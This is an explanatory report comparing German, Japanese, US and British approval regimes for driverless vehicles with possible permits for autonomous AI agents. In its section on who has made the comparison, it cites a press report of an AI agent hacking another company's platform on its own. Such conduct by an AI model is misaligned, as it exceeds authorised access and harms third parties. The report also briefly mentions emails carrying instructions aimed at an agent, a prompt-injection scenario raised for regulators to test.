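# National approval regimes for driverless vehicles as precedents for permitting autonomous AI agents

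## What does a driverless-vehicle permit regulate, and why compare it with permission for AI agents?

A driverless-vehicle permit is a public authority's permission to run a vehicle on public roads with nobody aboard who is responsible for driving it. Germany, Japan, several US states and Great Britain have each made rules for granting these permits. The best-known vehicles that need them are robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver. In September 2026 the American company Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city that month (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). Waymo had also planned to start commercial rides in London that month, but by mid-September it still had no permit there.

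Governments have much less experience with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, with little supervision. The European Union's AI Act, the most influential general law on AI, predates their widespread use, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act handles agents poorly. Some lawyers and engineers have therefore looked to the rules for driverless vehicles, because authorities have already had to decide when software may drive on public roads with no person at the controls.

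### The vehicle and the driver

Before automation, one set of road rules covered the design of vehicles and another covered the behaviour of drivers. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Great Britain, described this division in a joint 2022 report. The United Nations makes the same division, with one working party for vehicles' technical requirements and another for road traffic safety. Aviation has a similar arrangement. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) recounts that the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 made one government department responsible for both certifying aircraft and licensing pilots, though these were separate tasks.

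A vehicle standard sets a tolerance for a function, such as braking, in a well-defined situation, whereas a driving test samples a person's abilities. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan found that most licensing tests cover vision, knowledge of the rules and the motor skills that driving needs (Degroat, 2015, *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*). That is a small part of what drivers do. An examiner has probably not seen the candidate deal with a flooded road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The test works because the examiner can presume that a person who passes it has many other abilities. No driving test measures maturity, so the law relies on a minimum age.

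A driverless vehicle can still be checked, but there is no driver to examine because software does the driver's work. The Scottish Law Commission and its English partner describe the automated driving system (the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is switched on) as equipment fitted to a vehicle that also determines how the vehicle behaves. It therefore falls partly under the rules for vehicles and partly under the rules for drivers.

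One response is to give the software a driving test. Sivak and Schoettle proposed this in 2015, partly because sensors, maps and software vary from maker to maker, so self-driving cars will differ in ability much as people do. In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), London and Danks agreed that a driverless car would need something like a licence as a vehicle and another as a driver, but argued that no existing regulatory system could assess it as a driver. They gave the example of cruise control, which only has to hold a speed because the person at the wheel judges whether that speed suits the road and the traffic. An automated driving system has to make that judgement too. A performance standard presupposes a known situation, so it cannot easily measure whether software recognises which situation it is in, and London and Danks doubted that anyone could write a standard for that ability.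 They limited their objection to vehicles that work outside clear, well-defined contexts. A regulator can therefore reduce the problem by restricting where and when a vehicle may drive itself, which is one reason such restrictions are so prominent in driverless-vehicle permits.

At the federal level, the United States applies only the vehicle half of the law. Fortune (2024) reported that self-driving cars had to meet the safety standards for all passenger vehicles, but that federal guidance specific to them was voluntary and included no driving test. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can compel a recall if it identifies a defect in vehicles of one design. Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, thinks this works well for a faulty ignition switch, which is identical in every car of the model. He finds it much less suited to hazardous driving behavior, such as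 continuing to move after a collision, which has occurred in robotaxis from competing companies.

### Levels of automation

Suppose a passenger in Las Vegas orders a robotaxi from a hotel to the airport late in the evening, and the car arrives with nobody in the driver's seat. How much automation does it need?

Engineers and officials usually describe what a permit covers using the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, first published in 2014. The current edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards the system does the whole driving task while it is on.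 A Level 5 system could do so in any conditions a competent person could drive in.

The most important distinction for permits is between Level 3 and Level 4, and SAE International (2021) lists clearer wording on it first among the changes in the latest edition. At Level 3, someone must be ready to take over. That person may stop watching the road, but the system issues a request to intervene when it nears its limits, usually with a few seconds' notice, and safety then depends on the response. At Level 4, the system brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if nobody responds or nobody is there, so a person behind the wheel can sleep, which would be dangerous at Level 3.

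The Las Vegas car has to be at least Level 4, because nobody is in the front seat to take over, but it does not have to be Level 5. A Level 4 vehicle can complete a journey unaided if the whole trip stays within the conditions its makers planned for. The Scottish Law Commission and its English partner say that people often mistakenly believe such a car must be Level 5, and they found that even people working in the field understood the levels differently. Official documents are not always consistent either. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), gives the robotaxi as its example of Level 5 but describes the robotaxis that German makers plan to launch as Level 4.

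SAE assigns a level according to what the designers intend a feature to do, so two Level 4 cars may differ greatly in how well they drive. SAE also acknowledges in its document that no complete set of tests could verify a given system's level.

### Conditions, and what happens at their edge

The operational design domain consists of the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. The manufacturer sets this domain, which might be limited to a single town, motorways, daylight, speeds below 60 kilometres an hour, or any weather except snow. An authority separately sets the approved operating area, which is the particular roads or district where it allows a driverless vehicle to run. If the maker of the Las Vegas car had designed it for dry city streets by day and night, those conditions would be its operational design domain, but an authority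 might still keep it off the roads around the airport.

If a storm heavier than the system was designed for breaks halfway through the ride, the system has no driver to hand over to. It may continue slowly until it finds somewhere to stop, but it must reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state required when a vehicle cannot safely continue. German law requires the vehicle to stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights, with due regard to the traffic, to protect its occupants and everybody else.

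Stopping can cause harm, however. In February 2023 a Waymo car stopped in a San Francisco street and held up the traffic behind it because someone had not fully closed a back door. If the passenger in Las Vegas leaves her door ajar when she gets out, her car may likewise be safe where it stops but hold up traffic, which is more serious if an ambulance is waiting behind it.

### What an authority can grant

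Type approval is a public authority's certificate, given before sale, that a vehicle design meets technical rules. The authority has samples from the production line tested and checks how the maker will keep later vehicles consistent with them. The maker may then build any number of vehicles to that design. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority checks afterwards, if at all. The United States uses self-certification for ordinary cars, but Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) pointed out that there were then no performance standards for self-driving against which a maker could certify anything.

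Both procedures concern a vehicle's design, whereas an operating permit allows an organisation to run a driverless vehicle or service. An authority can therefore take away a company's permission to operate without showing that every car of that model is defective. Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, had its operating permit suspended after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023.

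An applicant for any of these permissions may have to supply a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the Las Vegas ride, one part might be the claim that the car will stop safely if a sensor fails at night, together with the test records and the reasoning that connects them to the claim. The English commission and the Scottish Law Commission recommended that a developer submit a safety case before its vehicle counts as self-driving in law, and that it show it can keep the vehicle safe afterwards.

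### An agent at work

An employee arranging a two-day meeting for forty staff in Manchester might give an AI agent the dates, a budget, and access to the firm's email and payment card. The agent looks up hotels, writes to several, negotiates the room rate, pays a deposit and answers the chosen hotel's questions about the menu. Nobody tells it which hotels to approach or how hard to bargain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this "solution autonomy", meaning that the person sets the goal and the system finds the means, if necessary by recruiting other AI systems. A robotaxi passenger is in much the same position, since she names the airport and the car chooses the lane.

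Such an agent is general-purpose because the same system could reconcile invoices or write software the next day. It typically consists of a large language model and "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets the model browse the web, remember earlier steps and operate other programs.

Four parties matter in the Manchester booking. The developer built the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, here the firm. The user is the employee who gave it the task. The affected third parties had no say in the matter: the hotel, for instance, or a family whose provisional reservation the hotel drops to make room for forty sales staff. Often a further company stands between developer and deployer and adapts the model for business travel or some other trade. (Usage varies. Reed and colleagues keep the word "deployer" for this intermediate company, whereas the AI Act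 applies it to the organisation that uses the system.)

Knowledge is divided among the parties in this chain. Reed and colleagues write that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models, while users know their own purposes but may not know about faults that others found earlier in the chain. Waymo, by contrast, both develops its driving system and offers rides in it.

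### Who has compared them, and on what ground

The engineer Missy Cummings, who became senior safety adviser at the US road-safety agency, made the comparison on technical grounds in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). She argued that a language model predicts the next word and a self-driving system predicts the next steering input, both by statistical inference from training data.

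She drew five lessons. First, removing the driver moves human error into the code, where it is harder to deal with. Second, failures are hard to foresee. By May 2022, for example, the agency had 758 complaints of Tesla cars braking for no apparent reason. Third, statistical guesses are a poor substitute for judgement under uncertainty. A Cruise robotaxi wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, stopped halfway through its own left turn, and was hit by that car. Fourth, models need continual upkeep. Another Cruise car ran into an articulated bus after estimating the position of its rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. Fifth, failures can affect a whole system, as when about twenty Cruise vehicles lost their connection and jammed a street. She concluded that regulators should define operating boundaries for systems that use AI and issue permits accordingly.

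Whether the car crashes are also evidence about language models depends on how much of the crashes the shared method explains. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) gives Cummings some support on this point. The survey reports that researchers have begun to use language models to predict how other road users will move. It also finds that fine-tuning, the further training that fits a general model to a particular task, changes the model's behaviour and so voids earlier validation. The same would be true of a model adapted to book hotels. However, one of Cummings's contrasts is out of date. She wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you, which was a fair description of models that only answered questions. Agents can also take actions, and Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 press report of an OpenAI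 agent that hacked another company's platform by itself.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, bases its classification of AI agents on control rather than technique. Under British law, responsibility moves from the person in the car to the company behind the system once the vehicle drives itself. The brief proposes five levels of agent autonomy so that responsibility for agents could shift in the same way. It acknowledges that vehicles differ from agents because they have a body and a narrower scope.

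*Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) classifies the ways an AI agent can relate to people, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly concerned levels of autonomy. It draws on research on mixed traffic, in which automated and human-driven cars share the road, and identifies six types of relation: passive, deterministic (the agent follows a fixed routine), assistive, cooperative, competitive and confrontational. The first four come from an earlier survey of how people interact with generative AI. Lorente and colleagues added the last two because research on vehicles showed that a machine that helps one person can be working against another. A robotaxi, for example, assists its passenger and competes with the taxi driver. The Manchester agent assists the firm, competes with everyone else who wants those rooms, and may end up in confrontation with the hotel over a cancellation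 fee. The scheme is preliminary, has not been tested in experiments, and does not deal with licensing. But it is relevant to permits, which exist largely for the sake of people other than the user, because it shows that a system can serve its user perfectly and still be a problem for others, which levels of autonomy do not capture.

Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more public trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. That may be so, but if London and Danks are right, an exam could build trust while revealing little about whether a system is safe.

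Reed and colleagues are sceptical of the comparison because rules for self-driving vehicles concentrate on testing and certification before use and are specific to that one activity, "so that general conclusions are hard to draw". An authority that certifies a car knows that the car will drive, but an authority approving the Manchester agent could not know whether its next job would be a hotel booking or a payroll. This is a good reason to distrust any wholesale transfer of vehicle rules to AI agents, and to examine each mechanism separately.

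Driverless cars and AI agents both act among strangers who did not choose to deal with them, and no person controls either from moment to moment. But a car does one kind of task, on roads, under traffic law, and the chief danger is physical injury. A general-purpose agent does many kinds of task through other people's computer systems, where the more usual dangers are to money, data and the systems themselves. Agents are also harder to identify. A car is in one place at a time and carries a number plate, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and a hotel clerk who receives a message from one may never learn that an agent sent it.

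## How do Germany and Japan approve a driverless service?

In Germany and Japan, a driverless service needs permission from at least two authorities. One approves the vehicle or its driving equipment, and another approves its use on particular roads. Germany also requires registration and, where passengers pay, a transport permit, so a robotaxi company there needs four permissions.

### Four permissions in Germany

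Germany opened its roads to regular Level 4 operation in 2021, when parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz). Section 1d defines the terms. Section 1e lists the abilities a vehicle must have and the conditions for running it, section 1f the duties of those who make, keep and supervise it, and section 1g the data it must store. Section 1h covers driving functions that are installed in a car but inactive until someone activates them, and section 1i covers testing. The remaining three let the transport ministry write detailed rules, make exceptions for vehicles of public services such as the police, and order a review of the law. The detailed rules followed in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance usually shortened to AFGBV.

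Munich may be the first German city where an American robotaxi goes through the whole approval procedure. In September 2026 Waymo announced test drives there, with a public service to follow towards the end of 2027. Kizilirmak (2026), in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, explains that German law allows such a service only if it has a permit for the vehicle, an approved operating area, registration and a permit under passenger transport law. The first three must be obtained in that order.

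The manufacturer applies to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor authority, for the vehicle permit. (The German term, Betriebserlaubnis, literally means "operating permit", but the permit covers the vehicle, not the company that runs it.) The manufacturer must declare that the vehicle meets the functional requirements and will continue to meet them as its parts age. It must also submit an operating manual, a functional description, a safety concept, a cybersecurity concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. For weather and other conditions that cannot be reproduced in a test, it must supply other evidence that the vehicle can handle them.

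The KBA examines these documents and the driving function, and consults the Federal Office for Information Security about cybersecurity. A separate data protection authority checks how the manufacturer handles personal data. The manufacturer must also lend the KBA a vehicle, free of charge, so that it can check whether the car has the security measures described in the documents. The KBA picks test scenarios from the manufacturer's own catalogue, and some of the tests must take place in real traffic. Testers may deliberately cause faults or take the vehicle somewhere it was not designed to go. The KBA can hire an outside testing body for any of this work. One general permit covers all vehicles built in the same series.

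The permit describes the kind of area that the vehicle can manage by itself, but does not settle where it may drive. The ordinance's rule on recognising foreign permits calls this kind of area the "abstract operating area". The description might cover urban roads up to a certain speed, for example, without naming specific streets.

The second application comes from the keeper (Halter), the person or company that runs the vehicle for its own account and is responsible for it. In Munich that might be Waymo or a local partner. The keeper draws the proposed operating area on a digital map, describes the purpose of the service, and applies to the responsible state authority. For motorways under federal administration, the federal motorway company decides instead. The keeper must show that the technical supervisor, who can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres remotely, will be able to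 do so everywhere in the area at any time. The keeper also submits the vehicle permit and certificates of good conduct for the people in charge.

The state authority has to be satisfied on four points before it approves the area:

- According to its permit, the vehicle can handle the driving in this area by itself.
- The roads along the route meet the technical requirements stated in the permit.
- The service will not impair the safety and flow of traffic, or endanger people considerably more than ordinary local traffic does.
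- No other public interest, such as protection from noise and pollution, stands in the way.

The authority must consult the local government concerned but does not need its agreement. If an area crosses a state border, the authority on each side decides about its own part after hearing from the other. One approval can cover many identical vehicles. The authority can attach conditions at any time. The ordinance's example is an initial period in which the vehicles may not carry passengers or goods, so a company with both approvals might still have to run its cars empty around Munich at first.

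The third step is registration. The registration office requires the vehicle permit, the area approval and liability insurance. It then enters the restriction to the approved area in the vehicle's papers. This step is largely clerical, but it lets a police officer who stops the car find out which approval it runs under.

The fourth permission is a permit under the Passenger Transport Act (Personenbeförderungsgesetz), which has little to do with automation. Anyone who carries passengers in Germany for payment or as a business needs this permit and must have a place of business in the country. Since 2021 the Act has provided for on-demand services, a category that suits robotaxis, and it lets authorities grant temporary exceptions for trials of new kinds of transport. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cite a legal study which concluded that a keeper who satisfies the AFGBV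 has probably met most of the permit's requirements. Some of the older rules still suit robotaxis badly. For instance, hire cars must return to base between bookings, which makes little sense for a computer-dispatched fleet.

### Permission to test

Companies can also test a vehicle that has none of these approvals. Under section 1i, the KBA grants testing permits for vehicles whose automated or autonomous functions are still in development. The vehicle must already have an ordinary approval and have been modified since. Its keeper submits a development plan describing the modifications and the functions to be tested, and commits to supplying technical data about the trial. Everyone involved must be competent and reliable. A permit normally lasts for up to four years, and the KBA extends it by two years at a time if the conditions still hold and the trial so far has given no reason to refuse.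 For these trials, the KBA can waive most of the other rules.

The main safeguard in testing a Level 4 function is a technical supervisor, who must be on the spot and watch the operation constantly. It must also be possible to override the system on the spot at any time. A testing permit therefore relies on human attention in place of evidence that the manufacturer does not yet have. This is reasonable, and companies have used these permits. By April 2026 the KBA had approved about 250 test vehicles, while no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 vehicle permit.

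Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, describes a drawback of this arrangement in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). In practice a responsible person has to be in the vehicle throughout, so a company cannot find out how its service works without staff on board. Passengers presumably behave differently when no one is there to tell them that a door is open. Bitkom wants the law to expressly allow driverless testing, in two steps. The AFGBV already goes some way towards this, because a manufacturer or keeper may demonstrate the required functions in the operating area during a trial phase. However, this phase takes place without passengers, so it does not show how they behave either.

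### The European route and the 2026 amendment

The European Union has its own type approval for fully automated vehicles, under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated parking. An approval from one member state is valid in all of them, which is a considerable advantage over a German permit. But it covers only small series, up to 1,500 vehicles of a type a year. When a member of the European Parliament asked about this limit in 2022, the European Commission replied that the technical challenges were still great, that few prototypes existed, and that small series would let it gain experience before it wrote rules for larger ones. It hoped to have those rules by July 2024. The Parliament's research service still reported the limit in May 2026.

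Germany recently amended its law to accept this approval. Section 1e used to require the German vehicle permit. The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), proposed accepting an EU type approval under the Regulation, or a comparable approval that applies in Germany, in place of that permit. The Bundestag passed that part unchanged in March, and the amending Act is dated 12 May 2026.

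The EU approval replaces only the first of the four permissions. The Regulation requires the manufacturer to prove that the vehicle will pose no unreasonable risk in its defined area throughout its life, but it has no separate procedure for approving the area. Germany keeps its own procedure for this, so a van with an EU type approval would still need a state authority's consent before it could drive itself around Munich.

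The same Act amended only the testing section of the AFGBV. The provisions on area approval and registration still require a KBA permit, or a foreign one that the KBA has declared equivalent. An Act of parliament overrides an ordinance, so the European route ought to be open, but a cautious official who works from the ordinance could well ask for a document that the Act no longer requires.

The amendment changes the testing rules only modestly. Section 1i formerly covered vehicles for testing "development stages" of automated functions, and it now covers vehicles used for testing or development generally. The Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) carried this wording into the AFGBV and allowed the KBA to also exempt test vehicles from the general German rules on vehicle construction. It kept the requirement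 for an on-site supervisor.

### Do two authorities check the same thing?

Bitkom mainly complains that the regular procedure duplicates checks. Before the KBA issues a vehicle permit, it must establish that the vehicle will not impair traffic or endanger life and limb. The state authority must then consider traffic and danger again before it approves the area. It may commission a technical service to assess whether the area suits the vehicle's abilities, or make the keeper pay for further expert reports. In Bitkom's view, this allows local authorities to test abilities that the KBA has already approved. Bitkom wants the law to limit them to assessing whether the roads are suitable, and it wants the third of the four points, on traffic and danger, deleted.

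Bitkom has related complaints about expanding a fleet's operating area. If the area grows by a few streets, it is unclear whether the keeper needs a full new examination, and the papers of every vehicle in the fleet have to change. Requirements also differ from place to place, and the transport ministry's 2024 guide to area approvals is only a recommendation. Bitkom proposes making a revised guide binding, having the KBA share its data with the states on a digital platform, and eventually giving the KBA responsibility for area approvals too.

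This last idea is not new. A 2021 Bundestag paper records that the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, wanted to delete the words that gave area approval to the state authorities, and to name the KBA and the states' road traffic authorities together in related provisions. It is a little surprising that the states asked to share a power they were about to receive. Parliament left area approval with the state authorities.

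Bitkom has a point about repeated technical tests. A state road authority is unlikely to know more about sensors than the KBA does, and having sixteen states repeat the KBA's work would be expensive and reveal little. But the ordinance does not require this. The state authority must judge the vehicle's abilities from what the permit says about them, and may order outside reports only as far as the application requires. It is hard to say whether authorities would go further in practice, because by late April 2026 no vehicle held the Level 4 permit needed for an ordinary area approval, and nobody had been through the whole procedure.

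The proposal to delete the third point is weaker, because the two authorities assess danger differently. The KBA considers the vehicle in general, while the state authority compares the service with the traffic already using the particular roads. A car may qualify for its vehicle permit and still be a nuisance on a narrow street beside a fire station, where a cautious stop that is harmless elsewhere would delay the fire engines. The KBA could not have known about that street, because nobody had proposed it when the manufacturer applied. A check of road markings and mobile reception might not reveal the problem either.

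Bitkom's own paper gives another reason to keep the third point. In it, Bitkom criticises the KBA's test as too absolute, because no activity is free of risk, and asks for the standard engineers use, the absence of unreasonable risk. Bitkom praises the third point for already taking this more sensible approach, but a few pages later proposes deleting that point.

A second check also gives the public some protection against mistakes in the first. The KBA works largely from documents and a scenario catalogue written by the manufacturer, while a local authority brings a different perspective and has to deal with the consequences of approval. This protection is limited because each authority may assume that the other has checked properly. It works best when the two authorities answer different questions, and the German law comes close to that. The sensible reform is to make the KBA's findings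 about the vehicle binding on the states and let the states assess the streets where it will operate.

### Japan's two approvals

Japan approves the vehicle separately from the place where it operates, much as Germany does, but divides the work between a ministry and a body connected with the police.

Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism approves automated driving equipment under the Road Transport Vehicle Act, which covers vehicle construction and safety. Since 2020 the Act has regulated this equipment as part of the vehicle, like brakes and steering. When the ministry approves the equipment, it also sets the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the equipment may drive. The German vehicle permit similarly describes the kind of area a vehicle can handle.

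An organisation needs permission to run a vehicle without a driver, even if the vehicle's equipment is approved. Japan has allowed such operation since 1 April 2023, when an amendment to the Road Traffic Act created a category called specified automated operation for Level 4 vehicles running with no driver. The organisation applies to the prefecture's public safety commission, a civilian board that oversees the local police. It submits an operating plan that sets out the vehicle, the route, the hours, what the vehicle will carry, and the staff and equipment for supervising it and dealing with accidents.

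The commission checks that the vehicle is suitable and that the plan stays within the ministry's conditions of use. The operator must be able to carry out its duties reliably, and the service must not seriously hinder other traffic. The service must also carry people or goods in a way that is likely to benefit the residents of the area. The AFGBV has no equivalent requirement, so Germany's state authority considers whether a driverless service would do harm on its roads but does not have to consider whether anyone there needs it.

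Before deciding, the commission must ask the transport ministry whether the vehicle and the plan fit the approved equipment, and ask the mayor of every municipality on the route about the benefit to residents. Neither the ministry nor the mayors have a formal veto, though a commission would presumably hesitate to overrule a mayor on what her town needs. Consulting the ministry answers Bitkom's complaint well. The commission still has to consider the vehicle, but it asks the authority that has already examined it.

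Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui prefecture, was the first place in Japan to complete the procedure. Its driverless vehicles are electric carts, similar to golf carts, which a national research institute developed with industrial partners. They travel about two kilometres along a former railway bed that is now a path they share with pedestrians and cyclists. A cable under the surface guides them, and their top speed under automated control is 12 kilometres an hour.

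The ministry approved the equipment on 30 March 2023. Its conditions of use required the cart to stay on the guide cable and below its speed limit, and barred it from driving itself at night, on ice, or in rain, snow or fog heavy enough to hide people from its sensors. Nobody could yet get permission to run it without a driver, because the new part of the Road Traffic Act did not take effect until 1 April. The Fukui Public Safety Commission permitted the operation on 11 May, and the service opened later that month.

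Six weeks is quick, and the circumstances help to explain it. The carts had already run on the same path for years in trials, most recently at Level 3. The town was a partner in the project, so its mayor was unlikely to object. Most importantly, the carts can drive themselves only above a buried cable, so the equipment approval had nearly settled the location before the commission looked at the plan. Eiheiji therefore shows that the two approvals can follow each other smoothly, but it is a weak test of the division between them. A robotaxi designed for any dry city street would be a much stronger test, because the second authority would have a real choice about where the robotaxi should go.

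### Could a model and its deployment have separate approvals?

Germany and Japan both divide approval between two authorities, in a way that does not depend on roads. One authority examines the machine and writes down the conditions in which it works. The other checks those conditions against an actual place and considers the people there. The second authority does not need to understand the software if the first has described the conditions clearly enough. A single technical examination can therefore serve many places.

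Under an equivalent regime for AI agents, the developer would apply for approval of the system, and the deployer would apply for separate approval of a particular use of it. In the Manchester hotel booking, the developer would show how the agent handles payments and how it responds when an incoming email contains instructions directed at it. The firm would apply to use the agent for business travel, with access to one mailbox and a card with a fixed limit. This fits Reed and colleagues' account of how developers and users know different things about a system, much as a car's manufacturer and its keeper know different things about the car.

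One difficulty is deciding what the first authority would approve. The KBA examines a complete vehicle, with its sensors, brakes and software. A language model is only part of an agent, and any later fine-tuning would void its validation, as Ullrich and colleagues found. If the first approval covered only the model, the second authority would have to examine the finished agent's abilities again, and the duplication that Bitkom complains of would become necessary. It would be better to approve the whole agent, including its scaffolding, and to treat any substantial alteration as a new system. This would burden the many companies that adapt other people's models, but firms that convert cars already bear the same burden.

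The written conditions are harder to transfer. A state authority can drive the proposed route and check whether it matches the KBA's description. A description of an agent's conditions could list the programs it may use, the data it may read and the sums it may spend, and an official could compare that list with the firm's plans if the agent only books hotels. But if the agent's tasks change from day to day, such as from booking hotels to reconciling invoices, the accurate description would be "office work", which gives the second authority almost nothing to compare. That authority would then have to approve each task, which would defeat the purpose of a general-purpose agent, or approve the deployer in general, which is a different kind of permission.

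AI agents also have no obvious second authority. On a road, the people at risk are mostly those who live or travel nearby, and a mayor can plausibly speak for them. The Manchester agent may deal with hotels in several countries, and the family that loses its provisional reservation could live anywhere. The closest equivalents are the regulators of particular trades, and Germany's fourth permission is a modest model for them. Passenger transport law applies to a robotaxi because it carries paying passengers, whoever or whatever drives it. An agent that sold insurance or advised patients would likewise enter a field where an existing regulator knows what can go wrong. Hotel booking has no such regulator, and an ordinary booking probably does not need one.

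Separate approvals for the system and its deployment therefore look workable for an agent with a settled job in a regulated trade. One examination of the system could support many deployments, and one deployment approval could cover many similar deployments, as a German area approval covers identical vehicles. The less settled the job is, the less there is to decide in the deployment approval, and the more regulators must rely on the system approval.

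## How do US states and Great Britain approve driverless vehicles?

Since the United States has no federal driving test for driverless cars, each state decides what a company must do before running them on its roads. In Georgia, the company must register and insure its cars. In California, it needs permits from two agencies, and it must complete two stages of testing before it can apply for full deployment. Great Britain has legislated for a single national scheme, but most of it has not started yet.

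### What the federal government checks

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover features such as brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may dispute a certification later. Waymo's robotaxis have little difficulty meeting the standards because they still have a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors.

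Amazon's subsidiary Zoox built a robotaxi without certain hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors, and at first certified it in the usual way as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA held that the standards required those features. In a letter to the agency, Zoox recognised that position but maintained that it had read the standards reasonably and in good faith. In August 2025 NHTSA granted an exemption for research and demonstration (Husch Blackwell, *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet*, 2025). According to Quartz (2026), Zoox could then give free rides but not charge fares.

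A commercial exemption followed on 31 July 2026. The notice from NHTSA (2026) waives parts of eight standards for two years, including those on wipers, rear visibility, brakes and occupant protection in a crash. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. The agency can judge this because it can compare the robotaxi with a car that meets the standards, for example by checking whether it stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal.

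Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA acknowledging that it has no performance requirements for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that it could not demand safer driving as part of an exemption decision. NHTSA still attached conditions that concern the driving. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, and Carrier Management (2026) reports that it must tell the agency about crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which may expand as the driving system matures.

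These authorisations are about the closest thing in federal law to an operating permit, but Zoox needs them because its vehicle has no steering wheel. Waymo, which also carries passengers in Las Vegas, does not need one. Tesla may not either. Axios reports that the company has not sought approval for its two-seat Cybercab and expects to certify the vehicle itself, since the government is removing many of the rules that would prevent this. The amount of federal supervision therefore depends on a vehicle's controls and mirrors, which are unrelated to how well its software drives.

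NHTSA is trying to fill this gap. It announced a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the first performance standards for automated driving, in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency is also working on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road. Until such standards exist, any check of a vehicle's driving before it enters service has to come from the states.

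### What the SELF DRIVE Act would take from the states

Congress may limit the states' power to make that check. In January 2026 the Republican Bob Latta and the Democrat Debbie Dingell published a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would be the first federal statute on the safety of automated vehicles. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a maker would have to prepare a safety case for each version of its driving system, certify that the case was complete, and give it to the federal government on request, but no regulator would have to approve it first.

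In return, a state could no longer prohibit a maker with a safety case from manufacturing or selling its vehicles, or from introducing them into interstate commerce. Nor could states require crash reports that a new federal database already covered. Sidley expects the draft to override much existing state law, but says its wording might still let states regulate vehicles already in use, for instance by revoking an operating licence. California might then be able to remove a robotaxi from its roads even though it could not have refused to admit it. Robotaxi companies usually run their vehicles themselves instead of selling them, so a court would have to decide whether refusing to let such a company operate counts as a ban on introducing its vehicles into commerce.

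Mark Fagan, who lectures on public policy at Harvard, defends a division of this kind in The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*. He thinks the federal government should define and certify the safety requirements for driverless vehicles, while states control their operation, as they do for other vehicles. A single technical examination would spare companies from proving the same thing fifty times, a burden much like the one Bitkom complains about in the German states. However, Fagan's proposal includes federal certification, whereas the January draft would leave certification to the maker and take a check away from the states without giving it to anybody else.

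Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and the existing ones contain many exact measurements. Sidley notes that the draft would instead have makers explain how their vehicles respond "appropriately" to people likely to be nearby. This is another weakness of the draft, because a regulator who found a safety case unconvincing would have trouble showing that the maker had broken a rule.

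Latta introduced the bill on 5 February. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) confirms that the bill kept the safety-case requirement and would also allow makers to remove manual controls. The subcommittee advanced it by 12 to 11, according to the action log in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted against the bill, though she still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually. They had not agreed on one by mid-June (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

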